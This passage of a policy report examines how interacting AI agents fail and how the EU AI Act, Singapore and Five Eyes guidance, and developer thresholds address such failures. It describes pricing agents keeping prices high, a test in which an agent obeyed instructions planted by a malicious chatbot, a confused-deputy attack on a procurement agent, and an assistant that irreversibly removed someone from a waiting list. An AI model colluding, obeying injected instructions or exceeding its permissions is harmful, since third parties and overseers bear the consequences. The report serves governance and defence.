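However, the groups also developed preferences that the agents had not shown individually. When there were only two letters, an agent with no memory chose each about equally often, but the groups favoured one of them. This preference came from how the agents responded to experience. After two failed encounters in one test, an agent chose the letter M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters in its memory, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would have had the same rate in both cases. The difference grew as the agents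 met repeatedly.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the group switched. The number needed depended on the letter, because a group gave up its less favoured letter more easily.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions emerged from the interaction. The naming game is well known in social science, so the models may have reproduced what they had learned about it in training. Such recall could explain why the groups agreed on a letter, but it less easily explains why agents with no initial preference formed groups that favoured M over Q.

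### Teams that share a task

Sellers and fishers have partly opposed interests, but agents can fail even when they are meant to work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,600 records of tasks from seven popular systems in which agents divide up work such as programming. It identified 14 types of failure in three groups. Some came from the system's design, such as repeating a finished step or not knowing when to stop. Others arose between agents, such as when one withheld information or ignored another's message. The rest were failures to check the result properly. The study does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the records come from test tasks.

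Cemri and colleagues also noted that teams often gained little over single agents on standard tests. But the gain can be large when a task splits easily into parts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several helpers scored about 90% higher than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. Part of that gain may come from extra computation, since Anthropic said such teams used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat.

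Dividing a task can also help someone with bad intentions. Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that a human adversary could misuse a combination of models that had each passed safety checks. Some policy papers cite this result without mentioning the adversary.

### Agents in live use

There is much less evidence from agents in real use. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups (the gap between price and cost) grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That study covers AI pricing in general, so it cannot show what happens when two language models compete. Keppo and colleagues write that firms began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

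Other live evidence comes mainly from incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An incident can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also draws only general conclusions. According to Reid and colleagues, it finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add further risks.

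### What a test of one agent could have caught

A tester could have found some of these failures by examining a single agent on its own. Others appear only if the tester gives the agent an invented history or a simulated partner, and some appear only in the real group.

| Setting | What a test of one agent could find | What depends on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | An agent repeats steps or skips its final check | Another agent ignores a message or withholds information |
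| Shared resources | An agent cannot work out a sustainable catch | Agents that know the sustainable catch still take more |
| Conventions | With invented memories, an agent responds differently to equivalent letters | The group settles on one letter, and a minority can overturn it |
| Pricing | With a simulated rival, an agent cuts its price after the rival does | The sellers in a particular market keep prices high |

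Testing a single agent is most useful when the agent lacks a skill. Asking one agent how much five fishers can safely take would identify many of the weaker models in GovSim. In the naming game, Ashery and colleagues found the source of the group's bias by giving individual agents different memories, and a test without those memories would have missed it.

Pricing is harder to test this way. Fish and colleagues first checked each model in a market with no competitors. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, which is partly why they chose it for the main experiment. Charging the monopoly price is competent pricing when there is no rival. In Germany, a trial at a station with no local competitors would have shown no increase in margins.

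Testing pricing software against a simulated rival would reveal more. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could do this and flag programs that punish price cuts. As with the two laptop sellers, though, this reaction alone does not show whether the programs are colluding or competing normally. Prices also depend on how many agents are competing. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three agents with the same model and instructions kept prices 36% above the competitive level, while five kept them 3% above it.

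## How far does the EU AI Act reach networks of agents?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. It has no chapter on agents. The Act covers an agent as an AI system, and it may also cover the agent's underlying model as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that others build systems on. The duties for systems and models apply under different conditions.

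### Purpose and systemic risk

The duties that the Act imposes for an AI system depend mainly on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Annex III lists purposes that make a system "high-risk" in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can also be high-risk, which reflects the Act's origin in product-safety law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and monitor it after sale. The Act imposes few or no duties for most other systems.

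Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk even if its provider names no particular purpose. If the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes it.

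The Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capability. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

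Neither trigger depends on how many other agents a system meets or how they interact. The agent that buys laptops has no purpose listed in Annex III. Under the European Commission's draft, software that compares tenders does not become high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one.

### Dates and legal force

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These dates hold whether or not technical standards are ready.

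The delay was partly due to late standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the main transparency duties since August 2026.

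Much of what the Act means for agents therefore depends on guidance, and some of that guidance is unfinished.

| Document | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk (Article 6) | Draft of 19 May 2026; consultation closed on 23 July |
| Guidelines on duties along the value chain (Article 25) | In preparation when the May draft appeared |
| Guidelines on transparency (Article 50) | Final since 20 July 2026 |
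| Guidance on serious incidents (Article 73) | Draft of September 2025; apparently no final version |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Final since July 2025; voluntary |

The compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. In mid-November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them takes a risk.

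### Three agents and one applicant

Suppose an employer uses three agents, each from a different software company, to hire for a job. The screening agent rejects applicants who lack the required qualifications. The ranking agent scores the rest and updates its list every day. The scheduling agent writes to the top-ranked applicants and arranges interviews. All three agents read from and write to the same database of applicants.

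A deaf applicant passes the screening and ranks high. She asks the scheduling agent for a sign-language interpreter, and the first available date is three weeks away. The scheduling agent enters that date in the database. The ranking agent has instructions to prefer people who can start soon, so it treats the late date as a sign of low availability and moves her down the list. The scheduling agent then cancels her interview, even though each agent has worked as its provider designed it.

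The screening and ranking agents are clearly high-risk. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, and the draft guidelines include ranking tools even where a recruiter can overrule them. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove the classification, because it does not change the system's purpose.

The scheduling agent looks exempt. Article 6(3) exempts several kinds of system, including those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. One of the Commission's examples of an exempt system is an interview scheduler that records requests for sign-language interpretation.

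If regulators classified each agent separately, the agent that supplied the harmful data would have almost no duties. The draft avoids this by treating several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It applies the same principle to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions" if the linked parts together serve a high-risk purpose. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Here the interview dates affect the ranking, so the scheduling agent should lose its exemption. Gowling WLG, a law firm, concludes that companies must assess such multi-agent systems end to end.

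### Finding a provider for the combination

A combined system needs a provider to test and document it, but no software company sold this combination. Article 25 partly addresses this by giving a provider's duties to a deployer or other third party that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer arguably did this when it let the ranking agent read the scheduling agent's entries.

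This rule makes one party responsible for the whole, which is an advantage over three separate files. But the employer may know little about how the agents work. The original provider must normally give a new provider information and technical access, though it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the scheduling company's contract could therefore leave the employer without the documents it needs.

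Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and most suppliers of its components. This suits a supply chain that people arrange in advance, but it works less well if the ranking agent finds a scheduling agent in a public directory during the task, because no person then decides to combine the two. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 could settle whether the firm that deployed the ranking agent counts as having made that decision.

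### Testing, instructions and oversight

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse expressly covers uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. The ranking company therefore cannot ignore the scheduling agent just because another firm built it. It could find this fault on its own by giving the ranking agent two applicants who differ only in their interview dates.

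It is hard to know which inputs to try. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila research institute in Quebec, Nugteren points out that a provider cannot test its system with every possible partner. The Act does not state how many partners, or which kinds, would be enough. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft AI, argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as multi-agent deployments become normal.

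Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that explain the system's characteristics and limits. If the ranking company states that interview dates affect scores, the employer can hide those dates from the ranking agent. But the ranking company may not know, and so could not disclose, that a late date can reveal a disability, because that follows from how the scheduling agent handles interpreters. The scheduling company has no duty under Article 13 as long as its product counts as exempt.

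Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, overrule and stop the system. In this case the employer can stop all three agents, but a recruiter may still miss the fault because the screen shows a ranked list and the applicant has moved out of view. To notice it, the recruiter would have to compare the lists before and after the scheduling agent's entry.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow each provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the systems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties are useful here because only the employer can see all three logs. They are weaker when each of the three sets of instructions is correct but none covers the agents in combination. They are also weaker because, as Nugteren notes, employers have no standard way to state, before they buy an agent, how it should coordinate with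 others or what it should log.

The employer may also not be a deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that the final transparency guidelines tie that role to responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used. A company that commissions an advertising agency without deciding whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, if an employer leaves recruitment to an agency, the duties under Article 26 might fall on the agency instead of the employer.

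### What the applicant learns

Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This applies to the scheduling agent, whether or not it is high-risk, because it writes to applicants. According to Nugteren, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on Article 50 treated actions as well as content as interaction. If a provider cannot tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent would have to disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is likely. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the final guidelines as non-binding.

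The applicant would therefore know that software arranged her interview, but Article 50 would not require anyone to tell her that another company's agent had lowered her rank. Article 26 partly fills this gap from December 2027 by requiring employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Neither article clearly requires anyone to explain that the decision passed through three agents. Nugteren wants the Commission to "clarify" that Article 50 requires this, but that would considerably extend a rule about telling people they are dealing with a machine.

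### The model inside the agents

If the three agents run on a highly capable model, Article 55 also applies, and requires the company that developed the model to evaluate it and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and the Commission presents it as a practical way to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing, however, the Code does not give signatories the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

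The Code addresses interaction between AI systems more directly than most of the Act does. Nugteren reports that it lists collusion and miscoordination among the propensities, or behavioral tendencies, that developers must evaluate in a model. It also lists interaction with other AI systems as a relevant capability, and techniques for safe ecosystems of agents as a form of mitigation.

Nugteren argues that such tests examine one model's tendencies and cannot detect dynamics that exist only when models interact. This claim is too strong, because a developer could test copies of its model together before release and see whether prices rise, as Fish and colleagues did with two sellers. But the developer could not test every rival's model, number of sellers or type of deployment, and earlier experiments found that the number of sellers and the type of deployment can determine the result.

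These tests would probably miss the hiring fault too, because it involves neither collusion nor a breakdown in a common plan, and the Code concerns systemic risks rather than ordinary discrimination. The Code's rules on responsibility also apply only within one firm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a provider must assign to its own people: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

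### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after sale. Article 72(2) requires this to include, "where relevant", an analysis of interaction with other AI systems. This duty comes closer than any other in the Act to a rule about networks. The ranking company would have to look at how data from the scheduling agent affect its scores.

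But each provider analyses only the interactions of its own system. The ranking company might see that late dates lower scores, and the scheduling company might see that requests for interpreters lead to late dates. Only someone with both findings could tell that deaf applicants lose interviews. Nugteren finds no mechanism in the Act through which providers would share such findings.

Similar problems affect incident reports. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete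 report first.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the Commission's draft guidance on this article assumes one system and one occurrence, so it misses harm that builds up through many interactions. In the hiring example, one cancelled interview looks minor, and the discrimination becomes visible only over hundreds of applications. They also object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to report what they have seen.

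Fernández Ashman and colleagues' criticism of the Commission's draft guidance is fair, but the Act's own wording is broader. It defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to harm "directly or indirectly" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An event can qualify even if no system malfunctions, and the wording does not prevent two providers from each having to report the same event. The Commission could therefore add interactions between agents to its guidance without changing the law. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also call the guidance legally binding from August 2026, but Article 73 describes it only as guidance to help providers comply.

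The deaf applicant's case might not be reportable anyway. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) summarises the draft as limiting reports about fundamental rights to large-scale infringements, though the draft gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example. A fault at one employer may be too small to report. The same two agents could cause a large-scale infringement across 500 employers, but each employer would know only about its own applicants.

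Even when everyone reports, the reports go to different authorities. The providers of the hiring agents would report to national authorities, while the developer of a model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The law-firm network act legal lists separate deadlines of two to 15 days for these model reports. Lawyers already disagree about whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was reportable to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts it.

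Finding the cause of a failure is hard even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best automated method identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15–30% of them. The experts had the full logs, which no single provider in the hiring example would have.

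The one option for people outside these companies is Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The deaf applicant could use it if she suspected a breach. It would not help a researcher who had found a harmful pattern if every provider had complied with the Act.

Article 73 applies from August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to Annex III purposes, such as hiring, until December 2027. Reports about hiring agents under Article 73 are therefore unlikely before then.

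### Agents with no common purpose

The Commission's draft classification guidelines work for the hiring example because all three agents serve one employer's decision. Applicants might use agents too, but the draft excludes software that helps a candidate tailor a CV or find suitable vacancies, because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

Thousands of these agents might learn which phrases get past the screening agent. As applications become more alike, the screening company tightens its filter, which starts rejecting qualified people who write their own CVs. The screening company has duties for its own product, but the CV companies have none under Annex III, and nobody set up the combination. The guidelines would not treat the agents as one system, because the agents serve opposing parties.

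Sellers' pricing agents are even further outside the high-risk category, because none of them has a high-risk purpose and treating them as one system would not give them one. More generally, Nugteren points out that the draft covers combinations with a common high-risk purpose, but not collective risks that arise between agents under separate control.

### Guidance or new categories

Nugteren mainly proposes explaining and supporting the present rules. Where contact with other agents is foreseeable, she wants providers to test how their systems behave under competition and conflicting instructions, and to say explicitly when they have not done so. Model providers would document known interaction properties, while system providers and deployers would do most of the testing because they see where the agents work. The European standards bodies would develop standards for agent identifiers and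 logs, and the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency would produce templates for buyers. The Commission and the AI Office would write guidance on joint investigations.

Most of this would help in the hiring example. A joint investigation could compare the two companies' findings, and a buyer could use a template to ask which data the ranking agent reads. But guidelines can only interpret existing duties, so they could clarify how the ranking company should apply Article 9 without extending it to a CV tool. Nugteren recommends pilots before detailed standards. That is sensible because companies know little about testing across company boundaries, but it also means firm requirements would come later.

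Other researchers want to change which systems count as high-risk. As Nugteren reports, Oueslati and Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a non-profit, argued in 2025 that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify updating Annex III. In the same year, Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo proposed a "Risk Jump", under which a sufficiently autonomous system would become high-risk whatever its field. Nugteren prefers to judge risk by both an agent's degree of initiative and the tools it can reach, because an agent that can only query a search engine poses less danger than one that can move money.

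Nugteren suggests that the Commission could act through Article 7, which lets it add uses to Annex III without a new law. The new uses must fall within the annex's eight existing areas. The Commission could add a type of hiring agent, but a trigger that applies in every field would need an amendment by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of interaction risk. The two bots that priced a biology textbook at $24 million followed simple rules and would have fallen below any reasonable autonomy threshold. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices changed with the number of sellers, though the agents were equally autonomous. An autonomy trigger would bring more agents under the Act, but their providers would still assess them one at a time.

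Some harms may belong under other laws. Nugteren herself would leave cartel-like behaviour to competition law and some risks in energy, health care and finance to those sectors' regulators. Competition law has an advantage for pricing agents because competition authorities already look at several firms together. In the deaf applicant's case, EU equality law prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not the employer used AI. She would still need evidence of what happened, and the AI Act's rules on logs and documentation could help provide it.

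### The case against adding duties

The Act's scope is deliberately narrow. According to the European Commission's draft, the closed list in Annex III keeps rules targeted and avoids needless burdens for most systems. If autonomy alone made a system high-risk, the provider of a holiday-booking agent could face much the same duties as the provider of a hiring agent. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, so such a rule might also reduce the variety of agents and make correlated failures more likely.

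The existing duties are not yet in effect. Parliament and the Council postponed them, partly because standards and national authorities were late. New duties on interaction would need tests that nobody has standardised, and regulators would have little experience judging the results. A provider that cannot know which other agents its own will interact with might respond with a long list of disclaimers, which would satisfy an inspector but not make any applicant safer.

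The evidence of harm is also limited. In a 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues found few deliberately connected agents in established firms. Most experiments on how agents interact are simulations. Nugteren's brief relies partly on an experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. She attributes this failure solely to interaction between the models, although the experiment involved a human adversary.

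These objections are strongest against an autonomy trigger and much weaker against guidance. Guidance could explain that Article 9 covers a foreseeable partner, or that two providers may both have to report one incident. Such explanations add no new category and could reduce uncertainty. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice, was still discussing in November 2026 whether to make AI agents one of its topics.

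Waiting also has a drawback. A high-risk system that reaches the market before December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A ranking agent sold in 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years while the agents around it change repeatedly. It might come to behave quite differently within the group, even though its own design had stayed the same.

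## Do other governments' frameworks, standards and company policies cover interaction?

Several governments now advise organisations about risks from interactions between AI agents. This advice is voluntary, though some of it is more specific than anything in the EU AI Act. California and New York have binding laws for companies that build very capable models, but these laws contain little about how agents behave together.

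It also matters whether a document only names a risk or calls for a specific action. A company can agree that errors spread between agents without changing anything. But if a customer or regulator asks it to test two agents together, they can check whether it has a test result.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

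IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added a section on multi-agent risks. The framework now lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In its example of conflict, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", where a company creates more agents than it can keep track of. It notes that researchers are still studying whether multi-agent systems bring qualitatively different risks.

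The most useful recommendation is to test agents individually and together, and to check what happens to the others when an attacker compromises one. Testing them together would have helped the employer whose three hiring agents cancelled a deaf applicant's interview. The employer could have run all three on pairs of invented applicants who differed only in whether they needed an interpreter, and compared who got an interview. It would not have needed to guess beforehand that interview dates affect the ranking, but it would still have needed to think of including a deaf applicant.

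IMDA also recommends logging interactions between agents, so that a company can find where a failure began. In the hiring example, the agents communicated only through a shared database, so a log of messages would be empty. The employer would need to record which agent wrote each database entry and which agents read it.

Small updates can also have large effects in a complex system. IMDA suggests a full review when a company changes an agent's model or its degree of autonomy, and a lighter one for minor changes such as refining a prompt. The lighter review may not be enough for agents that interact. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, two prompts that differed only in their advice about profit and sales led to different prices.

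Some advice that makes each agent safer also creates more interaction. In a case study on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent, which limits the damage any one agent can do. But the agents can still breach confidentiality in combination, and IMDA warns that agents that share context are more likely to expose sensitive data. Narrow permissions therefore need to come with limits on what the agents pass to each other.

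Most of the framework's case studies concern one organisation's own agents. One exception covers MSD, a pharmaceutical company that buys software with agents built in. By default, MSD confines each of these agents to its vendor's own product, because a vendor may have tested its agent there but not across several companies' platforms. Keeping the agents apart prevents many interaction failures, but it also rules out any benefit from connecting them.

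Google and three Singapore agencies tested a riskier kind of contact. They used an agent to check the safety of other companies' chatbots, then examined how it would respond if a malicious chatbot put instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes obeyed and went to whatever web address it was given. A company can run this kind of test without a real counterparty cooperating. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents, so more detailed advice may follow.

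### The Five Eyes guidance

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

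One of its scenarios involves a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took each action. Security specialists call the procurement agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using those privileges for them.

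The agencies recommend several specific controls on how agents deal with each other:

- Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, and both sides of an exchange prove their identity.
- A registry lists every authorised agent, and the system refuses access to any other.
- A unified audit log covers all interactions between agents.
- An agent can delegate a task only with approval, or with an expiry time and a record of who granted authority to whom.
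- Testers attack systems of several agents, or deliberately disrupt them, to see how they respond.
- Evaluators check whether an agent performs differently when other agents are present.

These controls are much easier to audit than a general duty to manage risk. An inspector can ask for the registry and try to connect an agent that isn't on it.

Authentication works better against impostors than against honest mistakes, because it shows which agent sent a message but not whether the message is true. The forecasting agent that misread 10,500 units as 105,000 would have passed every identity check. The agencies separately recommend checking critical outputs against several sources, which might have caught the error.

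They also propose that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human approve high-stakes actions as well. As with the bank's five fraud-detection agents, the extra approvals may add little if the agents share a model. The guidance doesn't call for the approving agents to run on different models.

The agencies consider analysing each component separately insufficient for assessing the whole system. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The analyst then asks when each command would be dangerous: if it came too early or too late, if it were wrong, or if nobody gave it. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case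 could happen.

For the buyer whose agent missed a lowered spending limit, the method would start with the loss, an unauthorised purchase. The diagram would show that the new limit goes to the access-management system, but that the agent checks its limit only once, at the start. The analyst could see that the agent might commit to a purchase under an old limit even though both the system and the agent worked as designed, because the fault is in the connection between them. But the method requires a diagram of the whole system, and when agents from several firms choose each other during a task, perhaps no firm can draw one.

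In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the guidance again after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. Only one agent was involved, and the agency treated the incident as an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way. But the harm fell on someone other than the assistant's user, and if many customers used such assistants, they could keep losing their places to each other's software.

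### When the other agent belongs to someone else

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder with several agents: attributing an outcome to the agents that caused it, authorising what each agent does, overseeing the agents while they work, and evaluating whether they are fit for purpose. The Singapore and Five Eyes documents offer measures for all four, but most require someone with authority over every agent. A company can list its own agents in a registry and test them together, but it cannot make a seller do either.

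A company can use contracts to set requirements for systems it doesn't run. IMDA advises organisations to settle obligations with outside suppliers and to ask for features such as a separate identity token for each agent and a record of the tools it calls. If the supplier can't provide them, the organisation should consider another product or restrict what the agent may do. This works when the supplier wants the company's business, but it is less useful with a counterparty that the agent finds on the open web and deals with only once.

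Australia's National AI Centre gives different advice depending on whose agents are interacting. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) recommends that a company evaluate its own agents together as a system, and agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation points with other organisations before their agents meet. If an agent connects to anonymous people or their agents, the company should assume it might face attack or manipulation and limit what the agent can reach. The article briefly summarises a 2026 study by Reid and colleagues, which makes no policy recommendations of its own, so neither document creates a duty. The Centre has announced further guidance on agents.

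Common technical standards could reduce the need for separate agreements. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public consultation, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which requires nothing of companies that deploy agents. In February, NIST started a wider programme. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its three parts: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents.

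Work on standards for agent protocols and identity deals with what passes between agents, so it could eventually address interaction more directly than a rule for each deployer. Standards can also gain force without a new law. A bank, for example, might adopt a voluntary standard because its supervisor expects it to or because a government customer requires it. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

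The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), a voluntary document from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI agents. The NIST framework organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The profile covers multi-agent systems as well as single agents. It suits a company that already uses the NIST framework, because the company can add agents to its existing process.

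OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. Three of the ten entries directly concern groups of agents: insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and rogue agents. The list also gives developers countermeasures for its risks. As a security list, it is more useful against attackers than against a failure such as two sellers' agents keeping prices high, which involves no break-in. The Five Eyes agencies include the list among their further resources.

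### Why thresholds for one model can miss a group

The safety policies of the leading AI developers start with individual models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework first appeared in 2023 and 2024. All three grew from the idea that a developer should decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test its models for them, and strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 version, for instance, set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

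A group of agents can cross such a threshold even when a single agent does not, most simply by making more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain system on each attempt. If N copies of the same model each try once and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ᴺ, which is 18% for 10 copies and 98% for 200. But if the attack requires knowledge that all the copies lack, they will all fail, however many there are.

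Copies can also divide the work. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 days, including 10 days of steps that must be done in sequence. If the rest divides perfectly, 100 agents can finish in 10 + 90/100 = 10.9 days. If a threshold were defined as completing the project within two weeks, 100 copies of the model would meet it, but one copy would not. However, 1,000 agents would still need slightly more than 10 days, and real agents also lose time to coordination, so many copies of a model are not equivalent to one model that is many times as capable.

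Other gains come from combining different models, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments. If the models come from different developers, the developers may not know that the combination exists, so neither can test it as part of its ordinary release process. The gain can also come after release, when somebody writes better software to connect the models or gives them a new tool. Tests done before release are then out of date, even though no model has changed.

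Developers have reasonable answers to part of this. Their policies can cover more than a single test of one copy without tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for evaluations with the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model access to tools and memory. The Five Eyes guidance recommends sampling many answers to the same prompt to draw out an agent's full abilities, which would reveal much of the gain from repeated attempts. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also limit how many copies one customer uses at once, but it can't do this once it has published the model for anyone to download.

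A threshold for one model also has a practical advantage, because a single company makes the decision and can withhold the model. No one has the same power over a group that forms after release. It would probably be better to keep the thresholds and widen the tests. A developer could test as many copies as its largest customer may run, with the same tools and means of communication, and repeat the test before raising that limit. This would be expensive, and a result for 100 copies might not hold for 10,000, but it would at least test the model as people use it.

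Goemans and colleagues also favour keeping rules for models, but their position paper, which came partly from Google DeepMind, does not commit the company to a new threshold.

### State laws that rely on company policies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A breach can cost up to $1 million.

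The law lets California enforce a developer's voluntary policy. If a developer promised to test 1,000 copies together, the state could penalise it for failing to do so. But the law largely lets developers choose their own thresholds, and does not require any for groups of agents.

The computing threshold also applies to each model separately. If ten companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total is twice the California threshold, but none of them is covered. A company that only deploys agents, such as the employer in the hiring example, has no duties under SB 53.

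The definition of catastrophic risk is also difficult to apply to harm that builds up slowly. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. "Materially contribute" is broad enough to include a harm with several causes, and an attack by many copies of one model could well count as a single incident. But if 10,000 agents each stole $200,000 in separate frauds, it is unclear whether a court would treat the thefts as one incident, even though the damage would total $2 billion.

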